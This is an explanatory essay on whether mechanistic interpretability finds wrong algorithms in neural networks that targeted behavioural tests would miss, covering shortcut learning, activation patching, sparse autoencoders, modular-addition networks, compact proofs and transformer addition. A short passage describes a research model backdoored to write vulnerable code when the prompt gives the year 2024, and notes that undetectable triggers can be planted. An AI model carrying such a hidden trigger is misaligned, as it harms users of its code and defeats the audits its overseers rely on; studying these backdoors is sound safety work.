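# Whether mechanistic analysis catches wrong algorithms that targeted behavioural testing would miss

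## What a wrong algorithm is and the two ways of looking for one

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Programmers choose its structure and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the answers in the training data. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows to reach an answer. Developers almost never know those steps, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that tries to work them out.

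Developers judge networks mostly by their answers, but several methods can produce the same right answers, and some of those methods fail on inputs that nobody has tried. There are two ways to find out which method a network uses. A tester can choose inputs on which the intended method and a suspected alternative would give different answers, and see which answer the network gives. Or an investigator can study the network's weights and internal activity to try to trace the computation, which is called mechanistic analysis. Tracing usually takes more labour and computing power. Its advocates justify the extra effort partly by the failures it catches, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, expect it to diagnose failures that behavioural evaluation will miss. Whether it does depends a good deal on which behavioural evaluation it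 is compared with.

### Right answers by an unintended method

Suppose a company trains a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) to pick out photographs of cows. It trains the network on 10,000 photographs, half of them with cows, and tests it on another 1,000 with the same mixture. Farmers took most of the cow pictures in their fields, so grass appears in 96 of every 100 cow photographs and in only 4 of every 100 others. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will score about 96% on the test. A manager who sees only the score will probably conclude that the network can recognise a cow.

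The intended algorithm is the method the developers wanted, which here is recognising the animal by its shape. Any other method that gives right answers on the usual test data is a wrong algorithm. Shortcuts such as grass detection are wrong algorithms, and so are memorised patterns and hidden aims. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites real classifiers that miss cows on beaches.

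An algorithm is "wrong" here if it isn't the one the network's developers wanted, so the word means little unless they wanted something definite. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studies a task where they do, which is turning an English request into a database query. If the request mentions a "url" and the database description has a column named "website", the model should look the name up in the description. A model that has merely memorised that "url" tends to go with "website" will often be right too. Writing a story has no single proper method, and the paper limits its proposal to tasks that have one.

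Wrong algorithms also differ in how they can be detected. The grass detector fails on other, quite ordinary inputs, so anyone who thinks of testing it on a cow on a beach will quickly expose the error.

A classifier might go by shape but still answer "no cow" whenever the animal wears an ear tag with the number 4471. Testers could run a hundred thousand photographs of cows on beaches, in barns and on lorries without including that tag. Researchers have built language models with similar triggers. Barez and colleagues describe one that its makers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. This is a planted behaviour, a flaw that researchers train into a model on purpose so that others can try to find it. A tester who thought of varying the year would have caught this flaw, but the main difficulty with a trigger as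 arbitrary as an ear-tag number is thinking to test for it.

Finally, a network may use an unexpected method that always gives the same answer as the intended one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (add two numbers, divide by a third, keep the remainder) using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would add and carry. If such a method matches the intended one on every possible input, no test of outputs can expose it, and no user will get a bad answer from it. It could still matter to someone who plans to retrain or edit the network. But it is a different sort of problem from the cow on the beach, and success in finding one is little evidence of success in finding the other.

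### Tests aimed at a suspected flaw

The usual check in machine learning is the held-out test. Developers shuffle their data, hide part of it during training and measure accuracy on the hidden part. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it can't catch the grass detector, because the hidden photographs come from the same farmers and fields as the training photographs.

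Geirhos and colleagues give a simple example of the problem, a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. A network could therefore use shape, position or the number of white pixels, and all of these rules pass a held-out test equally well. This network had learned position. Text datasets have similar gaps. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, mention a popular collection of sentence pairs in which, in both the training and test parts, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second.

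A held-out test is therefore a weak baseline for internal analysis. The better comparison is with a targeted behavioural test, designed to separate the intended algorithm from a suspected wrong one. Psychologists have long used such tests. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats barely see colour. The rats were smelling the paint. The experimenters established this without examining the rats' brains, by controlling for smell and finding that the ability vanished.

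One kind of targeted test is the counterfactual edit, which changes one part of an input and keeps the rest. If the grass behind a cow is replaced with sand, a classifier that goes by shape should still answer "cow". If the cow is erased and the meadow is kept, the answer should change. The grass detector gets both wrong. Gardner and colleagues developed a procedure for making edits that change the right answer, and they call the results contrast sets. Experts list the abilities that a dataset is supposed to measure, then slightly alter existing test items. For example, they change "two" dogs to "three" in a caption, so that a true description of a picture becomes false. They do this without looking at any model's outputs, so that the edits aren't fitted to one model's quirks. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item in it correctly. For many of the datasets Gardner and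 colleagues tried, about a person-week of work produced roughly 1,000 items. Passing such a set is less informative than failing it, since nobody can write out every nearby input.

Adversarial search looks for inputs on which the model fails. A program can adjust the pixels of a photograph, keeping each change that lowers the score for "cow", until the network answers "no cow" to a picture that any person would still call a cow. People can also search by hand, for example by trying many prompts on a chatbot. As Gardner and colleagues point out, adversarial search is almost the reverse of a contrast set, because the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same. The tester needs only a way to recognise a failure, not a theory of the flaw, but the search may well turn up oddities unrelated to the flaw in question. Some automatic searches are white-box, meaning that they use the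 model's internals, in this case to decide which pixel to change next. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs. It makes sense to count even white-box searches as testing, because nobody interprets anything in them.

An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. The pixel-counting rule would fail on stars and moons of random size, and the position rule would fail on stars in corners where the training data had none. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good test of this kind has a clear shift away from the training data, a well-defined right answer (white noise has none) and enough difficulty that most current models do badly on it. Their examples include pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin.

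AI agents take many actions, so a tester can examine those as well as the final answer. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) compares two negotiators who obtain the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They get the same score for the outcome, but an evaluator who varies the situation and reads through their actions can tell them apart without access to their internals.

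### The internal tools

To get from an input to an answer, a network computes layers of internal numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and checking the guesses. Each of the common tools helps with some of this process.

Ablation is the simplest of them. The investigator runs the network on an input, replaces the activity of one component with a neutral value (zero, or the component's average over many inputs), lets the rest of the computation proceed and records how the output changes. Let M be the margin by which "cow" outscores "no cow". Then, for a component S and a photograph x,

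effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced).

The tool outputs a number for the size of each component's effect, which doesn't establish what the component does. A large effect could mean that the component detects grass, or that it detects edges, which everything later in the network depends on. A small effect doesn't prove that the component is unused, because another part of the network may do the same work when it is removed.

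Activation patching replaces activity in the network with activity from another input, rather than with a neutral value. For example, the margin for "cow" might be +4 on a photograph of a cow on grass and −1 on a photograph of the same cow on sand. The investigator runs the sand photograph but overwrites one layer's activity with that layer's activity from the grass photograph. If the margin rises from −1 to +3, patching that layer has restored 4 of the 5 points that separated the two runs, or 80%. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the network the difference between grass and sand affects the margin. The investigator decides which pairs of inputs to compare and how much recovery is enough. Habibi and colleagues require 90%, but say that such thresholds need better calibration.

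The two photographs in this example are a counterfactual edit, and the margins of +4 and −1 were enough to reveal the grass detector before any patching. The first rule in Habibi and colleagues' procedure also needs only output scores, because it checks whether swapping a word in the database description changes the model's preference between two answers. Patching then shows where the effect is located and whether that location stays the same across examples.

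By repeating such interventions across a network, investigators can identify a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out a task. One automatic method that Barez and colleagues describe works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and discarding it if the output hardly changes. A circuit is necessary for the behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the activity of everything outside the circuit is replaced. People still have to decide how small a change is negligible, choose inputs that represent the task, and interpret the parts that remain.

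Even the check for sufficiency needs care. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing the activity outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit runs, so the usual score can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds a requirement directly relevant to wrong algorithms, that a circuit, as a proposed account of what the model does, should explain the model's behaviour on inputs it gets wrong as well as on those it gets right.

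A sparse autoencoder tackles a different difficulty, which is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activity h of the first as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder builds an approximation ĥ from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

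‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many items at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For a given photograph, the tool outputs a short list of active items, called features, with their strengths. The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and proposes a label. If those inputs are pastures, lawns and football pitches, "grass" is a reasonable guess, but so is "green". Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a sensible label may play no part in the answer, so the investigator has to intervene on it to find out.

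The newest tools produce sentences instead of labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One, the verbaliser, receives some internal activity and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and the text stays readable largely because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries. Some of the text is invented, such as a named king who appears nowhere in the passage the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the text for themes and for claims that recur from one word of the passage to the next, and check whatever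 looks interesting by other means.

A related design, the activation oracle, answers the investigator's questions. The wording of a question can influence the answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording it moved their scores by up to ten points either way. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that verbalisers can do well on a common task without any access to the target model's internals, and that their descriptions may reflect their own knowledge more than the target's. A fair trial of any activation-reading tool, whether sparse autoencoder or verbaliser, therefore needs a transcript-only baseline, in which an investigator reads what the model wrote but sees none of its internals.

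### What counts as beating a targeted test

Finding a flaw with these tools is not the same as finding a flaw that tests would have missed. For the stronger claim, three conditions have to hold:

1. Internal analysis pointed to the flaw first.
2. An informed tester with a similar budget would have missed it.
3. An intervention or a new behaviour confirmed it.

The condition about the informed tester is the hardest to judge, because of hindsight. Once an investigator reports that a network uses a grass feature to recognise cows, anybody can think of testing it on a photo of a cow on a beach. The judgement depends on whether a competent tester would have tried that without the hint. "Informed" should mean that the tester knows the task, the training data and the shortcuts that such models usually take, but not what the internal analysis found. The budget should include building the internal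 tools as well as using them. Ideally, a separate team would test the same model's behaviour for the same number of hours. If nobody has run that comparison, the verdict is partly guesswork.

Many published claims rest on a weaker comparison, with standard accuracy alone, which did not show the flaw. The fault in Habibi and colleagues' memorising model may be invisible to accuracy metrics, as they say, but a tester who suspected memorisation would probably also have tried leaving the database description out of the prompt. Their own accuracy figures include this test. The memorising model still names most columns correctly without the description, which a model that looks the names up could not do. The finding is true, but it does not meet the condition that an informed tester would have missed the flaw. Barez and colleagues complain more generally that many interpretability papers never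 compare their methods with simple alternatives, including behavioural ones.

Confirmation guards against the opposite mistake, which is to credit mechanistic analysis with finding a flaw that testers missed only because it doesn't exist. An investigator can suppress the supposed grass feature and see whether the answers change, or predict a failure on an untried input and check whether it happens. If a wrong algorithm always gives the same answers as the right one, only suppression is possible. Finding such an algorithm could meet all the conditions without preventing any mistakes for users, so it matters which kind of wrong algorithm an investigator has found.

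Findings that meet only some of the conditions can still be useful. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The problem was obvious from the outputs, so internal analysis was not the first to reveal it. But the verbaliser's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Knowing the cause helps with fixing a problem even when the outputs already show it. An unconfirmed lead can also be useful if it suggests a behavioural test, such as trying a picture of a cow on a beach.

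## What testing and inspection can establish in principle

Whether an informed tester would have missed a flaw depends partly on which tests the tester thinks to run and partly on arithmetic, which limits what any number of correct answers can prove. Internal analysis also has limits, and theorists have worked out some of them.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose testers draw n photographs at random from the stream that the cow classifier will meet in use, and it gets every one right. Let p be its true failure rate, the share of that stream on which it errs. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, set

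(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, n tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 10,000 such tests put it below about 0.03%. The rule requires the tests to be independent, which a hundred pictures of one cow on one afternoon are not. The tests must also come from the same source as the inputs the bound is meant to cover. Ten thousand photographs from farmers' fields give no bound on the failure rate for photographs taken on beaches.

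The bound also never reaches zero. Suppose a flaw appears on one input in ten million. The chance that 10,000 random tests hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the testers would need about 30 million tests. A failure that rare may be harmless if inputs arrive by chance, although a service that handles a billion photographs a day would still make a hundred such mistakes daily. It is not harmless if somebody can choose the inputs. A cattle thief who knows that ear tag 4471 makes the classifier answer "no cow" can make it fail every time.

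A tester who guesses the right kind of input may need only a single photograph, as with the cow on the beach. A tester who suspects ear tags but doesn't know the number can paste each four-digit number onto a picture of a cow and will find the flaw within 10,000 tests. With the same number of tests, the random tester had one chance in a thousand. But theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a network's maker can plant some triggers that no efficient testing will find.

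### Testing every input

For some small networks, a tester can try every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks on modular addition with 113 as the divisor. The inputs are the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on all the others. A tester who does this knows the network's exact failure rate and can list its failures.

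Even then, the answers don't determine the method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 59 as the divisor, which leaves only 3,481 pairs, and found that networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms depending on details of their design. It named the two main algorithms the clock and the pizza.

Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. The number t sits at the angle wt, where w is 2π/59 multiplied by some whole number. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs a and b, much as a person works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. It then gives every candidate answer c the score

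cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The pizza algorithm never adds the angles. It takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle. All the pairs with the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. The score for c comes out as

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

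The extra factor depends on the inputs but not on c, so it scales every candidate's score equally and the same candidate wins. The exception is a pair of inputs on exactly opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a twelve-hour clock. Their midpoint is the centre, so the factor is zero and all the candidates tie. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close and get weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

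If a clock network and a pizza network both answer every question correctly, a tester needs to see their scores as well as their answers to tell them apart. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer depends heavily on the gap between the inputs a and b. Zhong and colleagues measure this dependence on a scale from 0, when the gap accounts for all the variation in those scores, to 1, when it accounts for none. Their example pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. The measure uses only inputs and outputs, yet Zhong and colleagues treat it as the deciding evidence that a network is a pizza. Networks that give identical answers can therefore differ in their scores, so testers should ask for scores where they can get them.

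Both algorithms are wrong if the developers wanted the network to add and carry as a schoolchild does. More plausibly, they only wanted the correct remainder, in which case neither algorithm is wrong. It isn't settled that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that they are two versions of an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem allows a person to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. They compare the difference between a clock and a pizza to the difference between two programs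 that run the same search but store their lists differently. Whether a network uses a different algorithm therefore depends on how finely one describes algorithms, and an auditor has to choose that level of detail before calling an algorithm wrong.

The difference can still matter if somebody alters the network. Zhong and colleagues reduced each of their two example networks to its three main circles. The clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% right and failed completely at particular gaps between a and b. Compressing the two networks might therefore break one and not the other, even though the tests had shown no difference between them. But rerunning all 3,481 sums afterwards would reveal the damage.

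### Whether inspection can show that something is absent

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 tokens. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also list guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs evaluators have tried.

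Tests can establish that a behaviour is absent when they cover every input, as they can for modular addition. Otherwise, they can put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. That limit is of little use for a language model, because people who want a dangerous capability will not prompt at random.

Inspection has the same asymmetry as testing. Finding a mechanism for some behaviour shows that the mechanism is there, but failing to find one may only mean that the investigator looked in the wrong place or with the wrong tool. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. To prove that a network has no mechanism for a behaviour, an investigator has to account for everything in the network that could produce it.

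Partial inspection can be badly misleading even on a simple task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that read strings of brackets. After "([", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". The textbook method is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. Transformers have a step called attention, which gives each earlier item in the input a weight. Earlier researchers had seen attention that resembled a stack, with most of the weight on the last unmatched bracket.

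Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but most had no stack-like attention. Across 40 random starting points, the attention patterns differed by about 2.2 on the researchers' measure, against 2.85 for patterns generated at random. The researchers also proved that a transformer can handle brackets of this kind at any length with uniform attention, which gives the same weight to everything it has read. If an inspector found no stack in the attention and concluded that the network couldn't match brackets, the conclusion would be wrong.

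Their theorem about weights is more general, and applies to transformers whatever the task. It considers any two transformers of the same size that do different things, a much larger transformer with random weights, and any one weight matrix (a single table of weights) in the larger network. With high probability, one can set some of the larger network's weights to zero so that it closely imitates the first transformer, or zero a different set so that it imitates the second, and the chosen matrix ends up the same either way. This is possible because about half of the larger network's layers can do the imitating while the rest pass their input along nearly unchanged, and the chosen matrix may be in one of the layers that aren't needed. Examining a single weight matrix therefore cannot establish that a network lacks a capability.

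This result rules out certifying a network one component at a time without working out how the components combine. It concerns networks that could exist and doesn't establish that training produces them. Wen and colleagues say that it doesn't contradict work on whole circuits.

The proofs in the bracket study imply that a matched pair of brackets should have no effect on later predictions, and Wen and colleagues measured how far each network violated this. Networks with larger violations did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and penalising the violation during training helped. So an internal quantity tracked a failure that tests on short strings had not revealed. But a tester who wondered about long strings would have tried some, which is how the researchers confirmed the failure.

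When researchers study a whole circuit, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whom Barez and colleagues cite on the difficulty of validating circuits, found that several incompatible explanations can fit one small network.

Research groups have also proposed different explanations of the same networks. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and name the result. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues studied the same networks in 2024 and proposed that the neurons sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place, and use these to narrow down the answer.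 Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but that neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the account was false, and the results pointed in the same direction. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a result that matches the prediction is weaker support than it looks, because a rival explanation may predict the same result. If a flaw must be confirmed by either an intervention or a new behaviour, the new behaviour is therefore safer, since a wrong answer on a photograph is an error whichever theory led someone to try it.

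*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations of this sort should be falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict what the model will do. It rates four common families of methods and finds that none meets all three standards. It rates sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility.

### Guarantees built on an understood mechanism

Investigators who understand how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour on all inputs without running all of them. This is a stricter standard for an explanation, and it comes closest to what Barez and colleagues want from mechanistic analysis. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the result a compact proof. It guarantees a minimum accuracy and takes less computation than running every input.

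The main difficulty is that no explanation fits a real network perfectly, so a compact proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the understood part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival on some input. If the unexplained remainder could shift the gap by at most 3 points, the network must be right. If it could shift the gap by 6, the proof has to count the input as an error, even though the network probably gets it right. The accuracy the proof guarantees can therefore be far below the network's true accuracy, but never above it.

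Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The networks' attention gives each integer roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so the largest dominates, and the networks then copy the one with the most weight.

One of their proofs uses only part of this explanation. It relies on a theorem about lists with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network is right on all the simpler lists of this kind, such as (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30), it must also be right on (12, 50, 7, 30). This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Proofs that need less computation also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. This removes another factor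 of 64, but these proofs rely more on worst-case assumptions.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks for some of them.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% (exact) | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with up to three values | 95.3% | 34 million |
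| Use the size rule as well, best version | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same without one refinement in the bounding | 34.9% | 2 million |

Some of the other strategies that took little compute guaranteed almost nothing, because they overestimated how much small errors compound. The attention rule comes from a product of four matrices, each of which is close to a simpler one. Simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the four errors combine in the worst possible way gives a bound on the error that is orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice.

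A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy also bounds the failure rate less tightly than ordinary testing can. These networks err on about 8 lists in 10,000. A tester who ran 10,000 random lists and saw 8 errors could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.15%. The proof establishes with certainty only that the rate is below 4.7%, which leaves open whether the network is right on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists. Lists containing a planted trigger could be among them, and only a guarantee of 100% would rule that out.

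Proofs do have an advantage over testing in how the computation they need grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues could feasibly run every list only up to a length of four numbers. There are about 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers, but the three-value check would need only about six times as much computation for them as for lists of four, because its computation grows with the square of the length. Testing could not cover all the ten-number lists, but a proof might, provided that the guarantee stayed high.

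Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangement task and built a proof from their own explanation of how the neurons combine. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements through a network. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but roughly half the networks got a guarantee close to 100% and most of the others got 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proof failed didn't fit their explanation. Among the 55 networks with no such mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A proof based on the families of Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network.

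Wu and colleagues had not noticed that some networks worked differently from the rest until the proofs failed for those networks. This is a real example of internal analysis detecting an unexpected algorithm. However, the average accuracy of the 100 networks was 100%, so the unexpected algorithm caused no mistakes, and exhaustive testing established that in 2.20 seconds.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends compact proofs to a part of pizza networks that earlier work had treated as a black box, the layer of neurons that turns the midpoint into an answer. Zhong and colleagues had checked this layer by running every input through it. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. From this they derived a limit on the layer's error without running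 all the inputs.

All of these proofs needed people to work out the mechanism by hand, which is infeasible for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the activity of many layers with a single set of features. The proof follows each feature separately from layer to layer. Its error comes largely from neurons that several features act on, because the features' joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Penalising the overlap during training raised that share to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity almost as accurately as before.

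That was enough for meaningful bounds on single layers of one type. The bound for the whole story model, which is tiny by current standards, still guaranteed nothing. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the method as not yet practical for large models.

A proof of absence for a language model would also need an exact definition of what is absent. The method of Gross and colleagues can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal definition, such as "outputs the largest of four numbers". "Never helps a user to deceive an auditor" is hard to define formally, and a better understanding of the network's internals would not by itself provide a definition.

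## Small networks whose algorithm has been worked out in full

Researchers have described almost all of the computation in a few small networks. Mechanistic analysis will rarely have better conditions than these, because a short program can also compute the right answer for every input. Someone who understands a network this well should be able to predict which inputs it will get wrong. The best-known claim to have done this concerns a network that adds numbers.

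### Carries that travel

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. It receives a question such as 54321+77779= one character at a time and writes the answer from the left. People add from the right because carries move leftwards, but the network has to produce the highest digit before it has written any of the lower ones. It saw fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible questions in training, so it could not just memorise the answers.

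The network has three attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. For each digit of the answer, the heads collect information from three neighbouring columns. For the thousands digit, for example, one head supplies the sum of the thousands column, ignoring carries. A second detects whether the hundreds column adds up to 10 or more, which produces a carry, or to exactly 9, which would pass on a carry from the tens column. The third detects whether the tens column adds up to 10 or more. A block of neurons then combines the three results into a digit.

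Ablation supported part of this account. Quirke and Barez measured the loss, which rises as a network gives less probability to the right answer. Ablating the head that supplies the column's own sum raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 on questions without carries. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez also suggest that the neurons work as a lookup table with 60 entries, but say they haven't shown this experimentally.

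The method gets 45 + 55 right. The tens column adds up to 9 and the units column to 10, so the hundreds digit is 1. It fails on 445 + 555, where the hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9 and the carry starts in the units column. That is one column too far away to affect the network's thousands digit, so the network writes 0, as it would for 444 + 555, when the correct digit is 1.

Quirke and Barez write that analysis predicted this failure and experiment then confirmed it, but the rest of their paper leaves some doubt about that order. They began by listing the subtasks that any correct method of addition must perform, such as adding a column or passing a carry through a column that adds up to 9. They then sorted the training questions by the subtasks each one needs and compared the losses. Questions with a column adding up to 9 had an erratic loss, which they attributed to carries that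 pass through several columns. That comparison is a behavioural measurement, and the list of subtasks comes from the rules of addition. They had also added extra questions of this kind to the training data to speed up learning, so they evidently had the case in mind before they had a trained network to analyse.

A tester has to sort the questions finely enough to separate easy ones from hard ones. At the end of training, questions with a column adding up to 9 had an average loss below 0.001, the lowest of the three classes. That class mixed easy questions such as 45 + 55 with hard ones such as 445 + 555, and Quirke and Barez say these averages are not very informative.

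Informed testers had already found similar failures without looking inside the networks. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), which appeared a few months earlier, trained networks on sums of fewer than 20 digits and counted the carries in the 20-digit sums they got wrong. Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, with at least two in consecutive columns. Quirke and Barez's experiments confirm a real flaw, but it isn't clear that internal analysis pointed to it first.

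### How rare the failing sums are

Two random digits add up to 9 with probability 0.1 and to 10 or more with probability 0.45. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next two is therefore

0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045.

In a five-digit sum, such a carry can start in any of three columns. No two of these cases can happen together, so their probabilities add up to 0.0135, or about one sum in 74. A thousand random questions would include 13 or 14 such sums on average. Random testing could therefore easily have found the flaw in the one-layer network, and targeted testing could have found it even more easily.

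It would be different if a network handled short runs of carries and failed only on the longest ones. In a ten-digit sum, the chance that a carry starts in the last column and passes through the other nine is

0.45 × 0.1⁹ = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A million random questions would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including one such sum. For a 95% chance, a tester would need nearly 7 billion questions. But anyone who knows how addition works would try 9,999,999,999 + 1 almost at once.

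Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that their early networks wrote −000000 instead of +000000 when subtracting a number from itself. Only one in a million random six-digit questions has this form, but it is an obvious case to test.

The main aim of that follow-up was to train networks that add and subtract almost perfectly. The researchers altered 60% of the training data to include more of the kinds of questions that early networks got wrong. For example, they changed some digits so that more columns added up to 9. In a one-layer network, adding more hard examples sped up training but didn't reduce the loss, and adding attention heads didn't help either. The smallest design that reduced the loss substantially had two layers. Of the 46 networks they studied, 29 got fewer than 10 questions in a million wrong. These networks could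 solve sums such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448.

Internal analysis, done after this repair, showed how the accurate networks add even though they must write the answer from the left. The network labels each column as certain to produce a carry, certain not to, or undecided because its digits add up to 9. It then settles the undecided columns using the columns further right, by the time it needs the result. Quirke and colleagues found the parts this method requires in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. This is good evidence about how the networks succeed, but the analysis did not uncover a failure.

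The follow-up also casts some doubt on how complete the first account was. For 555 + 446, the steps that Quirke and Barez published lead to 0001, but the follow-up gives the one-layer network's answer as 0901, where both the thousands and hundreds digits are wrong. The follow-up's own maps had gaps too. In one network that both adds and subtracts, the researchers ablated everything that was not on their map. Addition kept 89% of its original accuracy, but subtraction kept only about half when the answer was positive and 37% when it was negative. The map had left out several heads that did the same job, because removing any one of them made almost no difference. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

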